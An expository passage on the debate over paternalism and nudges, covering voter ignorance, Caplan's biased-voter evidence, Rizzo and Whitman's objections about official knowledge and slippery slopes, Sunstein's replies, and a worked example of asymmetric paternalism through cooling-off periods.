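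Voters have even less reason than officials to get things right. Even a voter who believed she had a 5 percent chance of deciding an election, which is far above the real odds, would have only a twentieth of the incentive to study an issue that she would have if she decided it alone. In a 1998 poll that Glaeser cites, 63 percent of Americans wrongly thought their government spent more on foreign aid than on Medicare.

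Majority voting can correct individual errors or make them worse. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If that chance is only 40 percent, the majority will be wrong just as often, and everyone will have to live with the result. In a market, the 40 percent who were right could have acted on their own judgement.

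The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' errors do not cancel out because they lean in the same direction. Using a 1996 survey of economists and the general public, he found that the public underestimated the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, even after he controlled for differences such as income and political ideology. His method resembles the one used to estimate mistakes about sugary drinks, but the experts used for comparison are economists instead of dietitians. A critic of paternalism who accepts Caplan's evidence therefore has to accept that experts' judgments can sometimes be used to identify other people's mistakes.

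Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman doubt that even well-meaning officials could learn enough to correct people's biases. An official would have to know what people truly want, how large a bias is, how it varies between people, how it interacts with their other biases, and what they already do to control it. If a smoker already keeps cigarettes out of the house, a tax based on the average smoker's lack of self-control may deter him too much. The wide disagreement over how much car buyers undervalue fuel savings supports much of this argument.

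Officials may also be biased. *Behavioral Economics, Consumer Choice, and Regulatory Agencies*, published by the Mercatus Center, which favours free markets, warns of regulators who pursue one goal so zealously that they neglect everything else. It also cites Sunstein's reply that cost-benefit analysis can correct such biases. That helps when the costs and benefits are clear, but in the EPA's 2026 vehicle analysis, changing the number of years of fuel costs counted could turn a loss into a gain.

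### Do nudges lead to bans?

Rizzo and Whitman also warn of a slippery slope. A government might begin by changing a default, then make it harder to opt out, and finally ban the alternative. Each step looks like a small change from the last, and there is no obvious place to stop. Glaeser thinks this happened with cigarettes, where official campaigns against smoking seem to have increased support for taxes and restrictions. He adds that voters can see a tax rate and object to it, but they have a harder time monitoring a campaign that makes people ashamed of what they do.

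American pension law has moved some way down such a slope, from encouraging employers to enrol workers automatically to requiring them to do so in most new plans. But workers can still opt out, so it was possible to stop before forcing them to save.

Other critics fear the opposite, that nudges distract governments from stronger measures. Sunstein (2026), in *Nudging and Its Discontents*, replies that he has never seen this happen in North America or Europe. He points out that the White House office he led from 2009 to 2012 issued more than 2,000 regulations, most of which were not nudges, and that a person can support both graphic warnings and high taxes on cigarettes. His experience as an official is useful evidence, but he could not have seen what those governments would have done without nudges.

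The article, published on November 16, 2026, does not address the dispute over who should judge. Sunstein calls for research into which nudges really help people, "for example, by lengthening their lives". Longer life would be a clear and measurable standard, but it differs from making people better off as judged by themselves. Jane might live longer without her doughnuts but still prefer to eat them.

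### Choosing a default and limiting the harm

Thaler and Sunstein's best reply to their critics is that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put either the cake or the fruit at the front of the counter. She cannot give customers what they would have chosen anyway, because their choices depend on which she puts first. An employer likewise has to decide what happens to workers who never return the pension form, and a contribution of zero is as much a default as 3 percent.

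This argument shows that the employer cannot avoid the problem by doing nothing, but it does not show that the employer should aim to improve workers' lives. The employer could also require everyone to choose, like the company that set its new staff a deadline. The argument also does not apply to taxes, bans or graphic warnings, because a government can decide not to introduce them.

Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed a test for such policies in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). They favour "asymmetric paternalism", or rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and burden everyone else very little. One of their examples is a cooling-off period, such as the three days that American customers have to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers.

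Suppose such a rule saves each mistaken customer 50 dollars and costs every other customer 1 dollar in delay. If one customer in ten is mistaken, the average gain is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1 = 4.10 dollars, before counting the cost of running the rule and any effect on sellers' profits. If only one in 50 is mistaken, the average gain falls to 0.02 dollars. A government can therefore adopt the rule without knowing exactly how common the mistake is, which answers part of Rizzo and Whitman's objection.

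Glaeser replies that a government that makes bad decisions will misuse asymmetric paternalism too. But the possible harm is smaller. If officials are wrong and nobody is making a mistake, the cooling-off period costs each customer 1 dollar, while a ban would deprive customers of the product's entire benefit. The rule also leaves the final judgement to the customer, who has three days to decide whether she made a mistake.
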